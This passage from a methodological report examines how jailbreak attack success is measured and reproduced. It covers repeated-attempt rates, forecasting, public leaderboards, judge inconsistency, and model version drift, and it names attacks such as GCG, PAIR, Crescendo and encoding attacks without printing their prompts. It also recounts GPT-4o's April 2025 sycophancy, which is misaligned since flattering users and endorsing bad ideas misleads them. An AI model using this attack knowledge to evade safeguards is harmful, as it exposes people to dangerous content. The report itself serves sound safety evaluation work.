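A forecast can also fail because the Beta assumption is wrong. *Depth, Not Breadth* applied the method to a composed attack, meaning one built from several techniques, and found two distinct groups of requests. One group broke on almost every attempt, and the other broke rarely or never in a hundred attempts. A Beta distribution can't give any request a probability of exactly zero, so its forecast always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. The paper had to add a separate group of unbreakable requests, which makes the forecast level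 off below 100%. But a hundred failed attempts are too few to tell whether the true chance of success is zero or one in ten thousand, and the two give very different forecasts for an attacker with a million attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates don't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that growth changes to an exponential form at large $N$, and the paper argues that this is consistent with a side effect of short request lists. The argument is plausible because any finite list has a hardest request, and once the easier ones have broken, how fast the remaining failures disappear depends only on that request. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their fitted values are specific to the requests they chose and may change with another set.

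All of these methods assume that the thousandth attempt is made against the same system as the first. If a provider suspends an account after fifty attempts, the forecast no longer applies to that account.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company testing a model before release can send far fewer requests than users eventually will. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small test can predict the worst result among many more prompts. They estimated the probability that each prompt produces the bad behaviour, even if it had not yet done so. They then took the ten highest probabilities, transformed them with $-\log(-\log p)$ and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of how rare each value was. Extending the line predicts the probability for the worst prompt in ten thousand or a hundred thousand.

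The main tests covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, on Claude models from 2024. When the team used 900 prompts to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For forecasts about the single worst prompt, across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Underestimating risk is the worse error for safety, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution.

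A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to tell that a failure will probably appear soon after release. The method is also sensitive to which prompts are in the test, since only ten of them determine the line. Most of the results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence. A developer can compute this easily from the model's token probabilities, but someone who can see only text has to estimate it by sampling each prompt many times. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the tested ones, and adaptive attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones.

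### Attacks that budget for repetition

If repetition works so well, an attacker with limited computing power has to choose between improving the attack text and sending it more often. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025; accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026) studies this choice. Attacks that search for effective text usually use almost all their computation on the search, then test one output at temperature 0. In GCG, generating that output takes less than 0.01% of the computation.

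The team ran five existing attacks on four open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 requests and the judge from Souly and colleagues. They kept the search methods the same and changed only how many outputs they sampled and when. With the same amount of computation, this raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Matching the original success rate took up to a hundred times less computation. Many of the searches had little effect on how harmful the outputs were.

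Taking the best of many outputs raises the score, so Beyer and colleagues compare attacks using the same total compute for search and sampling combined. This would also make the comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation fairer, at least approximately. Safety rankings of models can change once sampling is counted, which is a good reason to distrust rankings based on single outputs at temperature 0. The size of the gain from sampling may not carry over to leading commercial models, where classifiers check the traffic and the provider may notice thousands of similar requests.

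### Two public measures

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public attack competitions, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models on chemical and biological weapons. The tests use private items and include both single-message and longer attacks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, added on November 17, 2026, scored 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological misuse. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, added a day later, scored 5.7% and 6.2%.

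If every item were equally vulnerable, a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would become a 76% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. By the ceiling argument, the real figure is probably lower for someone drawing at random from the same attacks, but we can't tell how much lower from the single-attempt average. An attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than either figure.

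Gray Swan's November competition shows how misleading the simple calculation can be. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each. Each message counted as an attempt, and 2.8% of attempts broke a model. If every attempt had a 2.8% chance, almost everyone who made that average number would have succeeded, yet only 1,179 people broke a model. Some may have sent only a few messages, and they surely differed in skill and in their choice of model. The success rate also ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. The 2.8% is the success rate across all messages in that competition, not the chance that a given person will succeed.

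FAR.AI's leaderboard reports a price instead. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from 67 known techniques and tested them on four models in July 2026. They first tried each one on eight requests per domain, dropped those that worked on fewer than half, and put the survivors through larger tests. Dividing the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks gives the headline cost:

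| Model | Universal jailbreaks found in 1,000 | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found |

FAR.AI also ran the baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues ask for, sending each of its 360 plain requests to every model ten times. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, and each of the other three models with at most one. Repeating a request therefore can't by itself explain the jailbreaks' success.

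The dollar figure depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. For Grok 4.5 and cyberattacks, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24. An appendix to the technical report estimates $206, after correcting for near-duplicates, for an attacker who needs one jailbreak and screens candidates cheaply. Without the screening, the estimate is $954. A stricter definition of "universal" lowers the estimate, because confirming success then takes fewer samples. The ranking of the four models is more trustworthy than the dollar figures, because it stayed the same under all of these changes.

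For the two models on which the search found no universal jailbreak, the technical report says that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to jailbreaks instead of attempts. The report gives the same figure for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the search also found nothing. The figure depends on how much FAR.AI tested, and a longer search that found nothing would have raised it. If none of 1,000 combinations of techniques works, the true share that work could still be 0.3%. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so about 300,000 working combinations could exist for Claude Fable 5 without contradicting the result. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

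The judge may have made the 75% threshold harder to reach, because it missed 23.6% of the real successes in a human-labelled sample. If it missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology it missed a third, so at that rate even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and fail. The miss rate can't have been the same for every jailbreak, since the same test found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Biology defences are also clearly stronger, as all four providers blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model answered. Still, a result of "none found" is weaker evidence in biology than in cyberattacks, where the judge missed only 11% of successes.

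Gray Swan and FAR.AI could rank the same two models in opposite orders without either being wrong. One model might block 999 of 1,000 jailbreaks completely but always fail against the last one. The average attack success rate per attempt is only 0.1%, yet anyone who learns that one jailbreak can use it for any request. Another model might fail on 2% of attempts, spread randomly across attacks and requests. It has no universal jailbreak, but an attacker who keeps trying can eventually get an answer to almost any single request.

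### Which number answers which question

A tester who logs the request, attack text, outcome and cost of every attempt can calculate most of these numbers later. Without that log, the choice of headline number determines which questions readers can answer from the report.

| Question | Number to report | What has to go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Did this failure ever happen? | One verified success | The complete transcript |
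| How often does a single attempt work? | ASR | The number of requests, and an interval clustered by request |
| Will someone who keeps trying get an answer? | ASR@N | The value of N, what changed between attempts, and the plain request's ASR@N |
| What would happen after far more attempts than anyone made? | A forecast of ASR@N | The fitted model, and the share of requests that never broke |
| Is one attack better than another, or one model safer? | The average difference on the same requests | Equal budgets, and the judge's errors on each side |
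| Can one technique be reused for many requests? | The share of requests that a single fixed attack breaks | The threshold for calling it universal |
| How hard is such a technique to find? | Cost per universal jailbreak | The attacker's assumed tools, and the size of the search if it found nothing |

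## How much results vary when an attack is repeated

Readers need to know how much results vary when nothing has changed before they can attribute a difference between two reports to a fix or a better attack. The obvious source of variation is the model's random sampling, but the server's arithmetic, the judge, and attack settings that papers often omit also contribute.

### Ten outputs from one prompt

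Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, for 10,329 prompts in total. They sampled ten outputs per prompt from each of 20 open-weight models at a temperature of 0.6, and used the judge from Souly and colleagues to score each output from 0 (worthless to an attacker) to 1 (the most harmful). For most prompts, all ten outputs got the same score. But about a quarter of prompts had a gap of 0.75 or more between their highest and lowest scores, and nearly one in five had at least one output that scored 0 and another that scored 1.

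A single output can therefore be badly misleading, but the range doesn't show how evenly the ten outputs were split between successes and failures. A prompt that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of producing at least one of each in ten outputs, so it will often show the same full range as a prompt that works half the time.

Results also vary when harmful requests are sent without a jailbreak. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 such requests on four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once with each combination of five random seeds and four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. At temperature 1.0 alone, 13% to 24% did.

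The share of unstable requests varied by topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern makes sense because models vary most where it is unclear what their developers wanted them to refuse. A test set with many copyright requests will give noisier results than one about weapons, even on the same model.

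The overall attack success rate (ASR) varies much less than the individual results. Suppose that 80 of 100 requests never succeed and the other 20 succeed half the time. Between two runs, about ten requests would change from success to failure or the reverse. The ASR would still be between 6% and 14% in about 95% of runs, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. A second team could therefore get a similar ASR but different results on about half of the 20 requests that can succeed.

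### Different answers at temperature 0

Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests changed label between runs even at temperature 0, which should remove the random draw. On one model, the judge alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes. An appendix to *The Great Pretender* describes sending 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two hosted Anthropic models at temperature 0. The outputs were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

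Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause to the way servers group requests. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects the answer. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to the much larger number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A language model adds up a huge number of terms to compute each token's score.

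A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The programs that do the arithmetic on its chips, called kernels, split their sums differently for different batch sizes to run fast. When the server gets busier, the batch grows, the order of the additions changes, and the tokens' scores shift very slightly. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, the shift can swap them, and all the text after that point may change.

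An AI company asked a large open-weight model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A model can likewise switch between refusing and answering the same prompt if the tokens that begin a refusal and an answer have nearly equal scores.

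Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in ordinary text generation to other users' requests, which unpredictably change the batch size and therefore the order in which numbers are added. It rejects the common explanation that the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, since an identical batch gives identical results every time. After the company rewrote the kernels to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

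That fix makes models run more slowly. In the company's test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. SGLang's deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so a tester can repeat a random draw exactly even above temperature 0.

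A provider with many customers faces a worse trade-off. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the fast kernels and controls the size of the batches they receive, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than the rewritten kernels. The existing deterministic modes can also fail to give repeatable results. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatched token scores in those of both SGLang and vLLM, another popular program, when it varied batch sizes and how the server splits up and reuses its work.

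Someone testing an open-weight model on their own hardware can use these modes to show that a particular output was real. Customers of a hosted model can't switch them on, so they should treat outputs at temperature 0 as random too. Even with perfect repeatability, a tester would need to repeat the attack with different seeds, because getting the same output 1,000 times from one seed doesn't show how often the attack works with others.

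### The same judge, asked ten times

*The Great Pretender*, by researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, starts from the complaint that jailbreaks with high published success rates often fail when someone tries them again. The paper introduces a measure called Consistency for Attack Success (CAS). Let $r_j$ be 1 if the judge's $j$-th verdict on a jailbreak is "harmful" and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$\text{CAS}(r,k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

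is 1 only if all $k$ verdicts are "harmful". ASR($k$) is the share of jailbreaks that pass this test. It can only fall as $k$ rises, whereas ASR@N can only rise with more attempts.

The researchers ran four automated attacks on five open-weight models and judged the outputs with two sizes of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text. Raising $k$ from one to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. The success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses a second model to rewrite the request, fell from 96% to 80%.

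The drop from ASR(1) to ASR(10) measures how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same text. It is little evidence of whether the model would comply again. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, the drop disappeared in every combination. If the judge had scored a fresh output from the model each time, some of those outputs would surely have failed even at that setting.

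Small inconsistencies in the judge add up quickly under this rule. A judge that flags an output 90% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. The largest drop in the paper was for an attack called Crescendo, whose ASR(10) was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at 1.0. A judge that flagged each of the successful outputs 90% of the time would have produced a similar drop, from 86% to about 30%.

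The abstract attributes a loss of up to 30 points to repeated trials, but in the detailed results the 30-point figure comes from a different change. An automated attack searches for a prompt until the judge returns enough "harmful" verdicts in a row, and the researchers varied how many it needed. Requiring ten instead of one raised the later ASR(10) by 12 to 30 points. Two papers testing the same attack could differ by that much because one stopped its search at the first lucky verdict.

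These numbers are rough. The paper attributes its widest spread between seeds, 50 points, partly to a set of only ten prompts, where one changed result moves the rate by 10 points. Its claim that a single verdict "inflates" the success rate is also debatable. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts in a row is stricter but not necessarily more accurate, because it rejects most outputs that the judge correctly flags nine times in ten. A majority vote would treat false positives and false negatives more evenly. It is still good practice to set the judge's temperature to 0 where possible and to report it. This makes the judge's verdicts consistent, but they may still be wrong.

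### Different judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways. One method counted any output without a refusal phrase as a success. Another used a classifier trained on human preferences. The last used a Qwen3 model with the scoring guide from Souly and colleagues. These are the average success rates for three of the attacks:

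| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Model with scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (fictional scenarios) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation into languages such as Scots Gaelic ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two methods and last under the third. The team read the 50 outputs that the classifier's selection step had picked for one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier passed most of the translation outputs but none of DeepInception's, so no method is always stricter than another. Part of the disagreement may arise because some attacks produce several outputs per request and the three methods choose among them differently.

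More attempts can widen the gap between scoring methods. With one attempt each, none of the 50 plain requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B under any scoring method. After 100 attempts at each, the success rate was 100% under the refusal-phrase rule and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. The outputs included incoherent and unrelated text.

Agreement rates can make judges look more alike than they are. Larsen compared two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found that they gave the same label 89.1% of the time. But most outputs were refusals, and two judges who both say "refusal" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

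$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Larsen's kappa was 0.62, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. The measured instability of Llama 3.1 8B also depended on the judge. With one judge, 32% of requests got more than one label, and with the other, 27% did.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels of outputs from five attacks on four open-weight models. Four common judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. One judge correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests, and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong label.

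Those figures cover only outputs that the judge from Souly and colleagues had already flagged, so they don't show that judges get half of all outputs wrong. The easy cases, mainly clear refusals, were missing. The people labelling the outputs also counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, while Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how useful it was. The result is still worrying for jailbreak reports, because their headline claims are based on flagged outputs. False alarms most affect attacks that generate thousands of outputs and keep the first one flagged. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

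### Variants of one attack

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and a paper's headline success rate usually comes from the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 variants of bijection learning, an encoding attack, on 100 requests. On Mistral 7B, the variants' success rates ranged from 0% to 81%, with an average of about 16%. Every request succeeded with at least one variant.

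They propose two measures to report alongside the best result. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the best and average success rates, divided by the best rate. Here it is $(81-15.94)/81$, or 0.80, where 0 would mean all variants worked equally well. Union Coverage is the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeded, here 100%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best variant succeeded on 17% of requests, but at least one variant succeeded on 43%. A developer who trained the model to refuse only the published variant could leave it vulnerable to other variants on many requests.

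The average depends on which variants the tester includes. On Mistral 7B, 20 of the 36 variants succeeded on 2% of requests or fewer, and adding more useless variants would make the attack look even more sensitive without changing what an attacker could do with it. The union combines 36 attempts at each request, one output per variant, so sending the best variant 36 times might have covered nearly as many requests. Maple and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from repetition.

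Changing how many outputs each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues first allowed a rewriting attack up to 25 outputs per request and DeepInception only one, and the rewriting attack led by 32 points on the Vicuna model. When both were allowed at most five, it trailed by 50 points. For this second comparison, they also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the output limit may not explain the whole reversal.

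Sampling temperature also varies between papers. According to *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), earlier studies tested three well-known attacks at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. In *The Great Pretender*, changing the target model's temperature moved success rates by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction. The paper concludes that authors needn't report the temperature, because the ranking of attacks stayed the same. Omitting it may be fine for ranking attacks, but a second team trying to reproduce a success rate could be off by up to 18 points because it used a different temperature.

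### Thirty rebuilt attacks

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn published papers into working code for 30 attacks. One agent planned the program, another wrote it, and a third checked it against the plan. The team then ran each attack on the model and test set from its paper, with the same judge where practical. Surprisingly, the new success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

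That average hides much larger errors, because misses in opposite directions cancel out. The new rates ranged from 16 points below the published ones to 20 points above, and the typical gap, ignoring its direction, was 5.7 points. Six of the 30 attacks missed by more than 10:

| Attack | Published rate | Rebuilt rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 |
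| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

The procedure also raised the average difference between rebuilt and published success rates. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, a more capable agent looked for the cause and repaired the code, but attacks that overshot didn't get this extra step. Six attacks did, and without it the average difference would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below zero. The largest overshoot, for SATA-MLM, came partly from stronger retries in the new code, so the rebuilt version wasn't quite the same attack. Half of the published rates were above 90%, which left those attacks little room to overshoot.

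Still, a typical gap of 5.7 points is respectable. If two teams each test 50 requests and the true success rate is 85%, chance alone can produce a difference with a standard deviation of up to about 7 points. The standard deviation of the 30 gaps is about 8. Many of the smaller gaps may therefore be noise, and the large ones are more likely to reflect a real difference in code, settings or judging.

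Fang and colleagues and Maple and colleagues studied different kinds of repetition, so their findings are compatible. Fang and colleagues used one published setting for each attack and tried to match everything else, while Maple and colleagues deliberately varied the settings. An attack can have an 81% success rate every time it is repeated with its best settings and still average 16% across all settings. Matching the original judge also copies its mistakes, so a rebuilt attack can reproduce a published rate that was wrong.

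For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions built with the original code to versions built from the paper alone. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. For an attack called GTA, leaving out the code cut the rate from 100% to about 51%. The code mostly supplied details that the papers didn't fully describe, such as default settings and output formats. Nearly all of the 30 tests used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024, so they measure how well old results repeat under matched conditions rather than how well the attacks work today.

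### How many repeats to make

A few attempts are often enough to identify a model's usual response to a single request. Larsen compared small samples from Llama 3.1 8B with the most common label across many runs. One output matched that label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0, where three outputs raised the figure to about 95%. When runs mixed several temperatures, it took ten outputs to get above 97%. The model refused most requests every time, which inflates these figures. They also don't show whether a small sample would catch rare successes, which can take far more than ten attempts to find.

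When estimating a success rate across many requests, adding requests usually helps more than repeating them. But if the attack includes a random search, the tester should rerun the whole search, since repeating only the final prompt hides the variation the search introduces. *The Great Pretender* recommends averaging results over at least three seeds. Three runs give only a crude idea of the spread, so the report should list each run's result. A tester who tries several variants should list them all and send the best one as many times as there were variants, so that readers can distinguish the effect of varying the prompt from the effect of making more attempts.

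The judge needs to be run more than once on each output only if its verdicts vary. If its temperature can't be set to 0, the advice in *A Coin Flip for Safety* amounts to asking for more than five verdicts on each output. The report should then give the split between verdicts as well as the final decision. Repeated verdicts won't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, so people should read a sample of the flagged outputs, and all of them when a claim depends on only a few. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

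Showing that an attack has stopped working takes more attempts than the original report used, because the original success rate was uncertain. In the March test, three successes in ten attempts were consistent with a true rate as low as 11%. At that rate, ten failures in a row in May would happen about 31% of the time. The second tester would have needed about 27 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. Even then, the tester would know that something had changed between March and May, but not what.

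## Identifying the system that was tested

The testers in March and May both wrote down the same model name, but how much that name fixes depends on the provider.

Some model names refer to snapshots, which are versions that the provider says it will not change. Others are aliases, which the provider can switch to a different version. A silent revision is a change to the served system that the provider doesn't announce or that doesn't appear in the model name.

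### What a model name fixes

Snapshots and aliases can look alike. Anthropic used to put a date in every snapshot's name, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the newest dated version. From the Claude 4.6 generation on, the short name is the snapshot's name, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. The name `claude-sonnet-4-6` is therefore enough to identify one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but a report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 needs the dated name to do so.

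OpenAI also gives its models dated names, such as `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13`, and shorter aliases. An alias doesn't always point to the newest version. A user's table in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows `gpt-4o` pointing to the August 2024 snapshot although a November 2024 one existed. Another alias, `chat-latest`, follows the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to it between June 24 and November 24, 2026, so a report that gives only this name needs a date to identify which model was tested.

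Google's rules are looser. For production use, it recommends "stable" model names, such as `gemini-3.5-flash`, which it says "usually don't change". On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated that model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same day, it redirected `gemini-3.7-flash`, released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who reruns a September jailbreak under either old name will get an answer from the replacement model.

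| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | Dated names | Dated names before Claude 4.6, undated ones since | "Stable" names, with exceptions |
| Moving names | `chat-latest` and other undated aliases | Undated names before Claude 4.6 | Names ending in `-latest`, with two weeks' notice of a switch |
| Notice before retirement | Six months for most models, three for specialised ones, as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days | At least two weeks for previews |
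| Request for a retired model | Refused on the standard service | Fails | Sometimes goes to a newer model |

An error message is better for reproducibility than a redirect, because the second tester knows immediately that the original model is gone. Google's cloud business, unlike its Gemini API, typically returns an error when a tester requests a retired model, according to Google's *Model versions*. A model can also disappear from one platform before another. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notes that Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for the Claude models they host, so a tester who finds a model gone from one platform should try the others.

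### Changes around a fixed snapshot

Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the system. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model name but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as minor and occasional. That is probably true for most customers, but jailbreaks are unusual because they often succeed or fail at the classifier. For example, the August update to Claude Fable 5's biology classifier did not change the model's name.

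A bug fix can change an attack's results as much as a change to safeguards can. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. The models' names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An image-based jailbreak that failed on September 23 might have failed only because the model couldn't read the image properly.

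A report should name the interface and the reasoning setting along with the model snapshot, because both can affect the result. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a separate monitor on agent work that can stop a conversation for review, but only on supported requests through one of its interfaces. GPT-6 Astra also has no setting that turns reasoning off, so nobody can use it to repeat a test that was run on an older model without reasoning.

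The seed and the backend fingerprint can help with some of this. The fingerprint is a code returned with the output that changes when the provider changes its serving setup. OpenAI introduced both for developers in November 2023, but promised only that repeated requests would mostly give the same output. Matching fingerprints don't prove that the classifiers matched, but a changed fingerprint is direct evidence of a revision, so testers should save the code whenever a response includes one.

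Anthropic has withdrawn the temperature setting, GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value for it, and Google deprecated it in July 2026. According to Anthropic, the setting still works on some older Claude models, but only through versions of the developer interface from before October 21, 2026, so the interface version also belongs in the report.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon posted conversations in which the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, behavior OpenAI called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update reached all users on April 25. Late on April 27 OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

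Users who reported on "GPT-4o" that week could have been using the old model, the new model, or the new model with a revised system prompt. A screenshot without a date and time doesn't show which one. The posted conversations show that the failure happened, and OpenAI confirmed it. But after the rollback, outsiders could no longer send prompts to the version that had failed, so they can't measure how often it failed or how much of the improvement came from the new system prompt alone.

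This case was easy to settle because OpenAI agreed with its critics. If it had denied the problem, the critics would have had only screenshots as evidence.

### The voting-answer test

Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how seven AI services answered voters' questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact. One in three of Claude's answers was inaccurate or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's.

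*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, November 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to a nonprofit's test by saying some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test went through the company's developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

If so, that answers most of the objection, but the claim that the results are "comparable" needs numbers to support it. Suppose the true error rate was 33% on the developer interface and 20% on the web. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the testers would need about 170 independent answers from each. With 30 from each, they would probably miss it and might well call the results comparable. They would also need to ask the same questions on the same days, because these services search the web and the pages they find change.

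The test results also suggest such a change. Over the whole period, the services cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites. In October, they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as social media, because their citations of social media had fallen sharply. The approaching election may explain part of this, but the size of the drop suggests that some providers changed how their services choose sources, which a model name would not show.

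The same argument came up in 2024, when Meta called an election test by journalists "meaningless" because they had used developer interfaces. Proof News replied in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that other companies build apps on these interfaces, so voters may be using them without knowing it. In *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, from the same period, Proof News found that the same model sometimes gave quite different answers through a chatbot than through a developer interface, because companies had added safeguards to their own chatbots.

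A test through the developer interface is good evidence about apps that other companies build on it, but weaker evidence about the provider's own chatbot. Testers can avoid most disputes about which product a result applies to by reporting results separately for each interface and naming the interface behind every headline figure.

### Detecting a silent revision

An outsider can often detect that a hosted system has changed by sending it the same control prompts at different times and comparing the outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this into a formal test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester collects a reference set of outputs, later collects another set with the same prompts and settings, and checks whether a single unchanged system could plausibly have produced both.

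The test needs a function $k(z,z')$ that measures how similar two outputs are. (Statisticians call it a kernel, but it has nothing to do with the chip programs of that name.) If $P$ is the reference system and $Q$ the later one, the distance between them is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]$$

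The first two terms are the average similarity of outputs within each set, and the last is twice the average similarity between the sets. If the systems are the same, outputs from different sets are as similar as outputs from the same set, and the terms cancel.

The March and May results give a small example. Let $k$ be 1 when two outputs are both successes or both failures, and 0 otherwise. March had three successes and seven failures, so two different March outputs match in 48 of 90 ordered pairs, or 53%. Two May outputs always match, and a March output matches a May output 70% of the time. The estimated distance is $0.53+1-2\times0.70$, or about 0.13.

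To judge whether 0.13 is large, the tester shuffles the twenty outputs into two random groups of ten, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. In 21% of shuffles, all three successes fall into the same group and the distance is again 0.13. Testers usually want this figure below 5% before they conclude that anything changed, so these twenty outputs aren't enough to show a change.

Reducing each output to success or failure discards nearly all of the text. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two outputs have the same token. If each word is a token, "The bank opened in London" and "The bank opened in Paris" match at four of five positions. The measure is crude because an extra word near the start would shift every later word to a different position. It still worked better with small samples than checking whether whole outputs were identical, because long outputs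 rarely are.

For their main experiments, the researchers took 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and had models continue each one for up to 50 tokens. They then altered the models in ways a provider might, including quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which biases word choice so that software can recognise the text later. With ten outputs per passage and a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median chance of detecting the change was 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting the mildest form of quantization.

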